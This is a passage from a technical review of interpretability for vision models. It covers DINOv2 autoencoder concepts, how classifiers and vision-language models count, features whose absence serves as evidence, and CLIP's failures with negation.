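They then computed the entropy of this pattern, which measures how evenly a concept is spread across positions. A concept equally strong at all 261 positions has an entropy of about 5.6, and one present at a single position has an entropy of 0. Most concepts were spread widely. One was active only on the class token, in every image, and probably just identifies that token.

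Hundreds of concepts were active only on the register tokens. Judging by the images that activate them, they respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion, depth of field and artistic style. A heatmap over the image cannot show these concepts, because register tokens have no location. A later paper, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), studies the same kind of DINOv2 model but would miss them, because it discards the class and register tokens. That choice suits its purpose of matching concepts to labelled regions.

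To confirm that one of the register concepts encodes motion blur, researchers could blur sharp photographs by different amounts and check whether the concept's activation rises with the blur. They would also need to check whether the classifier's answer depends on the concept.

Three other concepts were weakly active across the entire dataset. They indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Such dense concepts are unusual in a dictionary designed for sparse ones, but they make sense if the model always encodes rough position. In the earlier layers, a linear probe could recover a patch's exact location almost perfectly. Its accuracy dropped sharply after layer 8, and by the last layers the position information occupied only about two dimensions, which roughly resemble horizontal and vertical coordinates.

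DINOv2 could use this information to learn where objects usually appear, such as boats near the bottom of the picture, but Fel and colleagues do not show that the classifier does this. Because the information is rough, it would be enough to tell that an object is "at the bottom", but probably not to support a rule about the exact distance between two parts.

### Elsewhere concepts

For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts and illustrate them with a rabbit, a fox and a cat. In the rabbit image, the concept's activation map covers the surroundings and leaves a rabbit-shaped hole. Anyone who saw this map beside the prediction "rabbit" would naturally conclude that the classifier relies on the background.

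Fel and colleagues tested this by hiding random parts of the image 8,000 times and recording the concept's activation each time. The importance of pixel $i$ is the average activation when that pixel is visible:

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big]$$

where $x$ is the image, $m$ is a random mask that is 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones, and $f$ gives the concept's activation. The most important pixels were on the animal, even though the concept was active around it. When the animal disappeared, so did the concept. Masking creates strange images, but it does so wherever the mask falls, so strangeness alone would not explain why hiding the animal mattered most.

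A toy formula shows how the two maps can disagree. Let $r$ be 1 if there is a rabbit anywhere in the image and 0 otherwise, and let $o_t$ be 1 if patch $t$ shows part of the rabbit. Suppose the concept's activation is

$$z_t = r\,(1 - o_t)$$

The background patches have $z_t = 1$ only because attention has moved information about the rabbit into them. The formula does not depend on the background's appearance. The table compares this idealised concept with a real grass detector.

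| Image | Grass detector | Elsewhere concept for "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit on grass | active on the grass | active on the grass |
| Same grass, no rabbit | active everywhere | inactive |
| Same rabbit on sand | inactive | active on the sand |

The two concepts have the same heatmap for the original photograph, so that heatmap cannot distinguish them. The masking results support the second row for the Elsewhere concepts. The third row is a prediction that a background swap could test. If the concept weakened on sand, that would mean it depends partly on the grass.

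Elsewhere concepts are an extreme case of attention leakage, since the tokens that carry the evidence show none of the object. In a milder case from *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), a heatmap for the concept "TV" also highlighted books. The concept's direction may have picked up objects that often appear near televisions, or the tokens for the books may have contained information about the television. Hiding the television and recomputing the heatmap would help distinguish these explanations.

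### Is "learned negation" the right name?

Fel and colleagues describe the Elsewhere concepts as learned negation, and paraphrase one as "not the object, but the object exists". They are more cautious in a figure caption in the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. There they call the evidence "suggestive" of conditional negation and say the model may instead be distributing evidence for the object across other tokens.

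The cautious reading seems better. A concept that meant "no rabbit" would be active in an empty field, but the Elsewhere concept is inactive there. In the toy formula, the factor $1 - o_t$ acts as a "not" only within each patch, and the classifier averages over patches. The average activation is 0.75 when a rabbit covers a quarter of the image and 0 when the field is empty, so for the classifier the concept is evidence that a rabbit is present. Adding a rabbit to the empty field raises the average, so the concept is not a case of encoded absence either.

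The hole in the map may come from the autoencoder rather than DINOv2. The autoencoder keeps only about eight concepts per token. On the rabbit itself, concepts for fur, ears and eyes may take those places and push out a weaker signal that means "there is a rabbit in this image". The map would then have a rabbit-shaped hole even if DINOv2 had encoded that same signal, which involves no negation, in every token.

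Researchers could check this by looking at the concept strengths the autoencoder computes before it discards the weaker ones. If the concept is about as strong on the rabbit as on the grass at that stage, the limit on concepts per token created the hole. If it is already weak on the rabbit, DINOv2 itself represents the two kinds of patch differently, and "negation" would be a fairer description of what happens at each patch. Until someone runs that test, "off-object evidence" is a safer name, and an explanation of the rabbit photograph should list the concept as evidence from the rabbit, not from the grass.

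## Counting and the number of instances

A classifier that averages over patches, like the one Fel and colleagues studied on top of DINOv2, gives more weight to objects that cover more of the image. Many presence scores also average over patches, while others keep only the strongest patch. In either case, a reader cannot tell from a score for "wheel" whether the image contains one wheel or three.

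### How pooling loses the number

Suppose that an image has 256 patches, and that a wheel detector outputs 1 for each patch that shows a wheel and 0 for the rest. Two wheels of 8 patches each have an average score of

$$\frac{8 + 8}{256} = \frac{16}{256} = 0.0625$$

and so does a single wheel of 16 patches.

| Image | Maximum | Average | Separate wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wheel of 16 patches | 1 | 0.0625 | 1 |
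| Two wheels of 8 patches | 1 | 0.0625 | 2 |
| Two wheels of 4 patches | 1 | 0.03125 | 2 |

The average patch score measures how much of the image the wheels cover, not how many wheels there are. If the same two wheels are far enough from the camera to cover half the area, the average halves. Summing the patch scores has the same problem, because the sum is just the average multiplied by 256, the number of patches.

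To fill in the last column, a method has to separate the wheels before it adds anything up. The simplest way is to treat each group of touching patches as one wheel. This fails when the two rear wheels of a tricycle overlap in a side view, or when a lamp post in front of a wheel divides it in two.

### Crops, slots and variables

*Object Centric Concept Bottlenecks* separates objects with a detector. It crops the image around each detected object, computes concept strengths for every crop and for the whole image, and pools them. If $c_j$ is the strength of one concept in crop $j$, the main options are

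$$\max_j c_j, \qquad \sum_j c_j, \qquad \sum_j \mathbb{1}[c_j \neq 0]$$

The third option is to count the crops in which the concept appears. A weighted sum can then use this count. For example, if $n$ is the number of wheels, scores of $0$ for "unicycle", $n - 1.5$ for "bicycle" and $2n - 4$ for "tricycle" pick the right class for one, two and three wheels.

The number of crops can differ from the number of objects. In one of the paper's examples, the whole image yields the concept "pelican" and the crops reveal two pelicans. The published formula treats the whole image as a crop, so it would count three. A loose crop containing both birds would add one more to the count.

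With seven crops, counting scored higher than the maximum on PASCAL VOC (85.6 against 83.3) but lower on COCOLogic (59.8 against 65.3). Neither dataset tests instance counting. The PASCAL VOC task is to identify which kinds of object are present, and COCOLogic's number rules count categories. Its class "Pair of Pets" requires exactly two of the categories cat, dog and bird, so a cat and a dog qualify but two dogs do not.

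Slot models also separate instances, by grouping the contents of an image into a set of vectors, ideally one per object. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) explains that researchers usually fix the number of slots in advance, and that a poor choice makes the model split or merge objects. *MetaSlot* (2025) adapts the number to the scene. Even then, if a model assigns a whole bicycle to one slot, the number of slots does not give the number of wheels.

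Logic can express number without a special counting operation. "There are at least two wheels" is

$$\exists u\, \exists v\; \big(\text{wheel}(u) \wedge \text{wheel}(v) \wedge u \neq v\big)$$

Without the condition $u \neq v$, a single wheel could count as both $u$ and $v$. "Exactly two" also requires that every wheel be $u$ or $v$. If the detector outputs scores instead of yes or no, and "and" takes the lowest score of its parts, "at least two" gets the second-highest score. With scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 for three candidate regions, "at least two wheels" gets 0.90 and "at least three" gets 0.20.

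The relational concept bottlenecks of Barbiero and colleagues could use such a rule if their designers required each variable to stand for a different object. CoReX would need a larger change, because the spout term in its published teapot rule specifies an image and a concept but not an instance, so a second spout would have no separate term.

### Number-selective units

Some units in vision models are tuned to number. A unit tuned to four responds most strongly to four items and less to three or five. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) reported such units in a CNN designed for object recognition (*Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*). According to *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, the units' responses resemble those of number neurons in animals.

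Number-tuned units do not depend on learning about objects. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the weights of AlexNet's filters, showed the network between 1 and 30 dots, and still found units tuned to number. Finding such a unit in a trained classifier is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned to use number. Photographs may be different, since *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* found that the way a group of units jointly encodes number depended on training. The paper suggests that this encoding comes from learning to separate objects from their backgrounds.

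*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) found attention heads with recognisable roles, including "counting". CLIP's image vector contains a sum of contributions from its attention heads, so the paper could look for the text descriptions that account for most of the variation in each head's contribution. This is better evidence than a probe, because the contribution is part of the vector CLIP uses. But a head that only distinguished one person from a crowd could get the same label, and it wouldn't help tell two wheels from three.

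### What else changes with the number

A probe can predict the number of objects without anything in the model having counted them, because other properties of the image change too. If every dot is the same size, more dots cover more area. Researchers can shrink the dots to keep the total area $A$ constant, but the total length of their outlines then grows. For $n$ equal round dots, it is

$$2\sqrt{\pi n A}$$

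Replacing one dot with four equal dots of the same total area doubles the total perimeter. If the dots stay within a fixed region, density also rises with number, and many small dots begin to look like a fine texture, which CNNs are good at detecting.

No single set of images can remove all these cues, so Jang and colleagues used three sets of dot images. A good test of a probe is to train it on images where area rises with number, then test it on images where area falls as number rises. Some networks seem to represent number and area separately. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes a network trained to reconstruct images of up to 32 objects, in which some units responded to number and others to size.

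Probing also requires a comparison with the model's input. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counting Circuits* that on simple synthetic images a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed anything. Such a result shows only that the images are easy to tell apart.

### Where a count affects the answer

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count 1 to 10 black shapes, and it made no errors on its test images. Some shapes filled one patch and others three, so four small squares covered the same area as a small square and a rectangle. This weakens the link between number and area but does not remove it, because more shapes still tend to cover more patches.

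They then copied activations between pairs of images. In one pair, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square, in the same place. Copying the square's token from the first image into the second, in the middle layers, changed the answer from 1 to 2, so the token must have carried some information about the rest of the first image. With three or four shapes, similar edits often raised the answer without restoring the full count.

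Probe accuracy did not indicate which tokens affected the answer. Probes read the count poorly from the middle-layer tokens that changed the answer when copied. In the last layers, they read it from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer had any effect. Lepori and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the deeper layers of their same-or-different models.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small vision-language model to count black stones on a Go board. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training images had at most 49 stones. Its accuracy on images dropped from 100% to zero when there were 50 or more stones.

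To find out whether the vision encoder had failed, Pang and colleagues trained a probe to detect a black stone from a single patch token $z_i$, then added up its answers over the $L = 361$ positions on the board:

$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{L} f_{\text{probe}}(z_i)$$

The total was correct for up to 120 stones. The researchers conclude that the encoder represents the quantity and that the model fails to turn it into a number word. But they did the adding themselves, so the result shows that the encoder marks each stone, not that it represents how many there are.

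Two other experiments are more informative. In the first, the model judged whether an image and a list of characters contained the same number of items. It was over 70% accurate for 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%, so it had some information about quantities it could not name. In the second, masking the tokens of one to five stones lowered the model's answer by exactly that number, so the answer depends on those tokens. However, every stone fills exactly one patch, so removing a stone always removes the same area, and the model could be estimating area instead of counting. Varying the number of white stones prevents it from using the total area of all stones, but not the area of the black ones. Larger stones would separate the two explanations, because masking one patch of a four-patch stone should lower an area estimate by a quarter of a stone but leave a count unchanged.

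Che and colleagues studied a full-sized model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by copying activations between paired images with different numbers of dots in otherwise matching layouts. The answer depended on the image tokens up to layer 15, and then on the last token of the prompt, whose effect peaked at layer 23. About 5.5% of the attention heads noticeably affected the answer, including some that move information from the image to the text and later ones that gather it into a number. Extra dots also add black area, so these experiments trace the information behind the answer but don't show that it is purely a count.

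*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) tries to improve a model's answers by redirecting its attention towards the patches that contain objects. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that when a model answers wrongly, its activations can still match the correct count better than they match its answer. Strengthening the direction for the count improved accuracy, while strengthening random directions reduced it. An explanation that reads "three wheels" from the activations could therefore be correct about the image even though the model answers with a different number.

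### Counting benchmarks

The best current models count objects in ordinary images fairly well. *Vision Evals* (2026), run by the computer-vision company Roboflow and last updated on 10 November, tests whether models give the exact number of a specified thing in an image. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 90.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 86.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 86.0%. Qwen3.8 27B, the open-weight model with the best overall score, scored 64.9% on counting. More than half of the 68 models got over a third of the questions wrong.

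*AROMA* (2026), also from November, says large multimodal models count unreliably in cluttered scenes and when there are more objects than people can recognise at a glance. That description fits most models in Roboflow's table better than it fits the leading ones.

Models can count less accurately in simple pictures than in realistic ones. Che and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B counted one to ten black dots correctly 73.2% of the time, compared with 88.8% for objects in realistic generated images. They attribute the difference to the training data. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,000 synthetic images of dots and polygons, with extra adjustments to its attention, raised its accuracy on an outside set of photographs from 58.8% to 64.2%.

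### Counting or recalling what is typical

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs the dog in a photograph has may have counted them, or it may have only recognised the dog and recalled that dogs have four legs. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by changing the number of legs. Given a dog with five legs, a model should answer "five" if it counts correctly and "four" if it relies on recall. A miscount could also produce "four", but it could produce other numbers too, so a strong preference for "four" points to recall.

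Their 91 animal images show birds with three legs and mammals with five. Other images show altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. The table shows their average results on the altered images, in percent.

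| Alteration | Correct answers | Usual number given |
|---|---|---|
| Extra leg on an animal | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Extra element in a logo | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Star or stripe added to or removed from a flag | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess piece removed or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Row or column added to or removed from a game board | 2.3 | 93.5 |

The overall average accuracy of 17.05% also includes a set of grids with one odd cell and a set of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50%. Without the illusions, the average is about 11%. People did much better, counting an altered animal's legs correctly 93.75% of the time after seeing it for two seconds.

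Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy by 21 points and more than halved the rate of expected answers. This suggests that the surroundings helped trigger recall. A model's expectation can also come from the image itself. In the grids, many wrong answers matched the pattern in the neighbouring cells, which the models could not have memorised.

Vo and colleagues also tested whether information about the number of legs was available inside a smaller model, LLaVA-OneVision. A probe on its vision encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.3% of the time, while the model was at chance and nearly always answered "four". They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. However, an image generator had added the fifth leg to a finished picture, so the probe could have detected traces of the editing, or the extra leg's area, without counting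 legs.

Models that point at each item before counting did much better. Moondream, with only 2 billion parameters, counted the legs of the altered animals correctly 74.4% of the time. Molmo-72B scored 48.9% overall and 90.1% when it pointed. As in the binding experiments of Haputhanthri and colleagues, going through the objects one at a time seems to help. But pointing doesn't work for every task, and Moondream scored only 1.8% on the game boards.

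OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 84.7% on the chess pieces but 4.8% on the legs. These results don't cover the models that now lead Roboflow's table. A high score on ordinary photographs would not show whether a model is counting, because the usual number is often the right answer there.

### Which explanation methods can report a number

Few concept explanations can report a number, and the papers that introduced them do not test whether the reported number is correct.

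| Method | What its explanation can express |
|---|---|
| TCAV and standard concept bottlenecks | A number only if someone supplies a concept such as "three wheels" |
| ProtoPNet | The best match for each prototype, not how many matches there are |
| GEPC | A set of part names, in which "wheel" appears once |
| DisParQ | The effect of removing "wheel" as a whole |
| Object-centric bottleneck with count pooling | The number of crops in which a concept appears |
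| Relational concept bottleneck | "At least two", if its rules require different objects |

Count pooling comes closest to reporting a number in ordinary photographs, but it was evaluated on classification accuracy, not on whether its counts matched the number of objects. The relational models' Hanoi and rock-paper-scissors tasks did not require counting. An analyst using TCAV could look for a direction for "three" by collecting photographs of things with three wheels, but many would show tricycles and small children, so the direction might have little to do with number.

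Moondream explains a count more directly, although it is not a concept method. In Vo and colleagues' tests, its answer was the length of its list of points, so a reader could check each point against the picture and find the leg it missed. The list explains an answer to "how many?", but a classifier can output "tricycle" without producing one.

Researchers could test whether number affects that classifier by editing a photograph in two ways. The first edit would replace the three wheels with two larger ones of the same total area, and the second would shrink all three wheels. Both edits would have to leave the frame and axle unchanged. If the "tricycle" score fell after the first edit but not the second, area alone could not explain the result.

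## Features whose absence counts as evidence

A bicycle without a saddle, a mug without a spout and a search for "a kitchen with no toaster" all involve something absent from the picture, but they pose different problems for a model.

A classifier that adds up part scores can easily account for the absence of an expected part, such as a bicycle's saddle, because a low score for "saddle" lowers the score for "bicycle". Describing what is missing from a whole scene is harder. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, collected 12,118 images with captions that list missing safety features, such as the guard on an angle grinder. They limited the captions to safety because every photograph lacks countless things, and reporting that a building site has no basketball is true but useless. In explanations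 of classifiers, an absent feature is likewise worth mentioning only if adding it would change the output.

Jugs have spouts and mugs do not, so the absence of a spout helps to rule out a jug when identifying a mug. GEPC's rules cannot express this because they contain only parts that are present.

The kitchen search puts the absence into words, so the model has to process "no" correctly as well as recognise toasters.

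### Encoded absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, gave the mug's case a formal definition. Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is present in image $x$ and 0 if it is not, and let $f_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$. The neuron encodes the absence of the concept if

$$f_j([x, C=1]) < f_j([x, C=0])$$

The definition requires that adding the concept, while leaving the rest of the image unchanged, lowers the activation. This is broad, since any decrease counts, however small, and it needs to occur in only the image at hand. Even so, DINOv2's Elsewhere concepts do not meet it.

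Hesse and colleagues also show how a network can build such a neuron. It needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a source of positive input to keep it active the rest of the time. For the mug, the positive source could be a handle detector $h$, and the negative weight could come from a spout detector $s$:

$$z = 2h - 3s$$

Many networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

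| Image | $h$ | $s$ | $z$ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Same mug with a small spout added | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Jug | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Empty table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron is inactive for the empty table, which has no spout either, so "handle and no spout" describes it better than "no spout". If its positive input came from a constant instead of the handle detector, the neuron would be active for the empty table too.

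Classifiers usually convert their class scores into probabilities that sum to one, so a feature that raises one class's score can lower another class's probability without changing its score. Suppose that "mug" and "jug" are the only classes, with scores of 2 and 1. The probability of "mug" is then 0.73. If a spout raises the "jug" score to 3 and leaves the "mug" score at 2, the probability of "mug" falls to 0.27. If researchers measured only probabilities, almost every class would seem to encode the absence of other classes' features. Only a fall in the "mug" score itself, before the conversion, shows that the spout suppresses "mug".

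### Why attribution and maximisation miss it

Attribution methods, which produce most heatmaps, divide a score among the features of an image. In the example above, a feature's contribution is its activation times its weight. For the mug, the handle contributes 1.8 and the spout contributes $-3 \times 0 = 0$. The heatmap therefore highlights only the handle, even though a spout would have changed the result. Mugs rarely have spouts, so the spout's average contribution over a thousand mug photographs would still be near zero.

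Hesse and colleagues instead compute the attribution for a class on images of other classes. In a photograph of a jug, the spout contributes $-3 \times 0.8 = -2.4$ to the mug neuron, and the heatmap shows it as negative. Many attribution methods discard the sign of each contribution, which would again hide that the spout is evidence against a mug.

Another common way to interpret a neuron is to find the image or patch that activates it most. For the mug neuron, this is a large, clear handle with no spout nearby, so a viewer would probably name the neuron "handle". The patch with the lowest value of $z$ is a spout. Finding it requires the value before the ReLU, because afterwards the jug and the empty table both score zero.

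TCAV may not have this blind spot, because it measures how the class score would change if the activations moved towards a concept. The rate of change with respect to $s$ is −3 even in a photograph without a spout, so a TCAV score near 0 for "spout" on photographs of mugs would be a sign of suppression. But the analyst has to think of testing "spout" first, which isn't necessary when looking for the lowest activations.

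Hesse and colleagues checked their two methods on a tiny CNN trained to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. Every image also contained about ten red, blue or purple pixels. The network learned a positive weight from these pixels to the "no green" output and a negative weight from green. That output averaged 0.22 on images without a green pixel and −0.11 after the researchers added one. Ordinary attribution highlighted only the other colours, while attribution on images of the opposite class showed the green pixel as negative. A counterfactual method, which looks for a patch to swap between two images so that the answer changes, found the green pixel but could not show whether the network relied on its presence, its absence or both.

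### Inserting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in ordinary ImageNet classifiers. For each unit in a network's last layer before the classifier, they found the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a patch 48 pixels wide, less than 5% of the area of a standard 224-pixel image, into a random corner of each. The table gives the mean activation across units.

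| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patches for the unit | Most activating patches for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the mean from 2.98 to 2.68, and the least activating patches lowered it to 0.94. ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern. In a separate comparison of ResNet-50's blocks, the drop was large in the first and last blocks and much smaller in those between.

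The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the vision transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences. Such a broad definition makes this result less surprising, because they chose each unit's least activating patches from a large collection of photographs, and almost any unit that can take negative values will have some patch that lowers it.

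The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. For the two CNNs, the figures are averages over every position in a unit's map, before the ReLU. A patch can lower this average by producing a large negative value in its own corner, even if the unit's response to the dog in the middle stays the same. The ReLU may remove that negative value before it affects the answer. The vision transformer's class token hardly reacted to the patches, so for that model Hesse and colleagues recorded the lowest value among the tokens, which may reflect only the inserted patch.

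A test of ResNet-50's answers avoids these problems. For each image that the network classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important unit and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the image's border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of this effect is probably not due to absence, because a patch showing another breed of dog also adds evidence for that breed. They therefore repeated the test without letting any unit rise above its original activation, so the patches could only suppress units. The answer then changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. This is the best available estimate of how much encoded absences affect ResNet-50's answers. The effect is modest, but the test probably underestimates it because the patches targeted only one unit per image.

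One unit important for "Border Collie" responds to Border Collies and is suppressed by patches of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Hesse and colleagues propose that ruling out similar classes helps when the object is partly hidden. For example, a Border Collie with a covered snout is easier to recognise if nothing in the picture looks like a Leonberger. They illustrate this with three units, showing three of the eight lowest patches for each, picked by hand to make the concept clear. For at least two of the units, the eight patches also included other concepts.

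### A shortcut that survives as an absence

Encoded absence also lets a classifier keep a shortcut that its designers think they have removed. In ISIC, a dataset of skin lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions, and a classifier can learn to rely on them. Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version of this bias by adding an artificial coloured patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

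They trained one network without any correction. For another, they used an existing method that penalises attribution inside the coloured patch for the correct score, which here is always "benign". Their own method penalises both scores:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda\,\frac{|A_{\text{benign}}| + |A_{\text{malignant}}|}{\text{area of the patch}}$$

where $A$ is the attribution that falls inside the patch for each score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

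| Penalty | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Malignant, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Benign score only | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Both scores | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.88 |

On images without patches, average accuracy was 0.51 with no penalty, 0.77 with the benign penalty and 0.81 with both penalties. A network trained on images without the bias also reached 0.81, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias.

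That conclusion is too strong, because images without patches cannot show how a network responds to a patch. The method weakens the shortcut considerably but does not remove it. When only the malignant images had patches, the reverse of the training data, the average was 0.02 with no penalty, 0.41 with the benign penalty and 0.59 with both, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Even with both penalties, adding a patch to the malignant images cut accuracy on them from 0.88 to 0.43.

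The benign penalty fails because the network's answer depends on the difference between the benign and malignant scores. A patch can shift that difference by 2 toward "benign" either by adding 2 to the benign score or by subtracting 2 from the malignant score, and the penalty has no effect on the subtraction. In an example from Hesse and colleagues, the malignant score of a network with this penalty had strong negative attribution on the patch, so the absence of a patch had become evidence of cancer.

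The extra penalty also helped when the bias was present in only half of the training samples. When the bias was reversed, accuracy was 0.46 with the benign penalty alone and 0.64 with both penalties. For a vision transformer trained with the full bias, the improvement was smaller, from 0.56 to 0.60.

### What NOT means in a compositional explanation

Some explanations of neurons contain the word "not". In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas. They kept its overlap score and its focus on the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. Their beam search starts with single concepts, extends the best ones with AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten formulas with the highest overlap, and repeats. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" for future work.

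For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, the mean overlap score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, which is still a loose fit. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring". A longer formula that covers tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excludes football fields raised that unit's score from 0.05 to 0.17. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. Ten of these had the form "A and not B", such as "(water or river) and not blue".

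A small calculation shows what this "not" means. Suppose that a unit is active on 100 pixels and that people labelled 200 pixels as water, with 90 in common. The overlap score for "water" is

$$\frac{90}{100 + 200 - 90} \approx 0.43$$

Now suppose that half of the water is blue and that the unit is active on only five of those blue pixels. "Water and not blue" covers 100 pixels, 85 of them active, so its score is

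$$\frac{85}{100 + 100 - 85} \approx 0.74$$

The search would select the longer formula. But the calculation only counts pixels and doesn't test how the unit responds when blue is added to an image. The formula would be the same whether the unit had a negative weight from a blue detector or responded to muddy brown ripples and had no connection to blue. NOT therefore means that the active region and the concept seldom overlap, which doesn't establish that the concept suppresses the unit.

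Hesse and colleagues tested this by inserting patches of the concepts that the formulas exclude. VGG19 units with such formulas had a mean activation of 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones. In ResNet-50, the mean was 0.15 with both. This supports the distinction, but the test doesn't quite match what the formulas describe. "Water and not blue" describes a single place in the image, so a blue patch in a far corner need not affect the unit. Recolouring the water itself would be a better test.

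The formulas also describe only a unit's strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the search to several ranges of activation. This gives a fuller description but still relies on overlap. According to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), applying such formulas to vision transformers may require new ways of mapping activations onto the labelled image.

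### Pertinent negatives

Doctors often mention absent symptoms when they justify a diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of phlegm and chills points to flu. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows the medical term "pertinent negative" for a feature that has to be absent for a classifier to give its answer. In its main example, adding a short horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 3 would change the classifier's answer to 5, so the absence of that line is part of the explanation for the answer 3.

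To find a pertinent negative for an image $x_0$, the method searches for a small addition $\delta$ that changes the answer:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,f(x_0, \delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x_0 + \delta - AE(x_0 + \delta)\|_2^2$$

The term $f$ is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, with a set minimum, so minimizing it pushes the image into another class. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to a few pixels. In the last term, $AE$ is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic images. It reproduces unrealistic images badly, so this term penalizes them. The search may only add to the image.

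Adding and erasing are easy to tell apart for white digits on a black background, where a pixel value of zero means no ink. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most typical pixel value as "no signal". This does not work well, because black pixels in a photograph might show a cat, a tyre or the night sky. Brightening the pixels of a black cat removes part of the cat, and blackening part of a white wall may add what looks like a hole. Hesse and colleagues make the same objection, that if black stands for absence, nobody can tell whether a model relies on a missing concept or on the black pixels. An image editor that adds a realistic spout to a mug would avoid the problem, but someone would first have to choose a spout as the feature to add.

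A pertinent negative is not always an absence that the model encodes. Suppose a model scores an image of a 3 at 8 for "3" and 6 for "5", and adding a line raises the score for "5" to 9 without changing the score for "3". The line is a pertinent negative because adding it changes the answer, but it doesn't suppress the score for "3". *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, which fits this example because both identify a change that would alter the answer. Researchers have to look at the two scores separately to learn whether the new feature supports the rival class or suppresses the original one.

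### Searching for images without something

CLIP tends to match images to the objects a caption mentions, even if the caption says they are absent. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) measured this with NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In one task, a model searches for images that match a caption with an added denial, such as "There is no dog in the image". In another, it chooses among four descriptions, each of which says that some objects are present, that others are absent, or both.

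Most of the CLIP models tested scored close to 25% on the multiple-choice questions, the score expected from guessing. On photographs from the VOC2007 dataset, OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right description was affirmative and only 3% when it was a pure denial. The 3% score is far below chance, as would be expected of a model that ignored "not", because the correct denial names an object that is not in the picture, while the wrong options often name objects that are. Larger models did no better. On a chest x-ray task, two medical models scored 16 and 33 points lower when the question involved a negation.

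Later methods have largely closed the gap on these questions without improving CLIP's grasp of "no". Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, published in November, leave CLIP unchanged and use a small text model to split each caption into what it affirms and what it denies. For a pure denial, they measure the evidence $e$ that the object is present and reflect it around a reference value $r$:

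$$\text{score} = 2r - e$$

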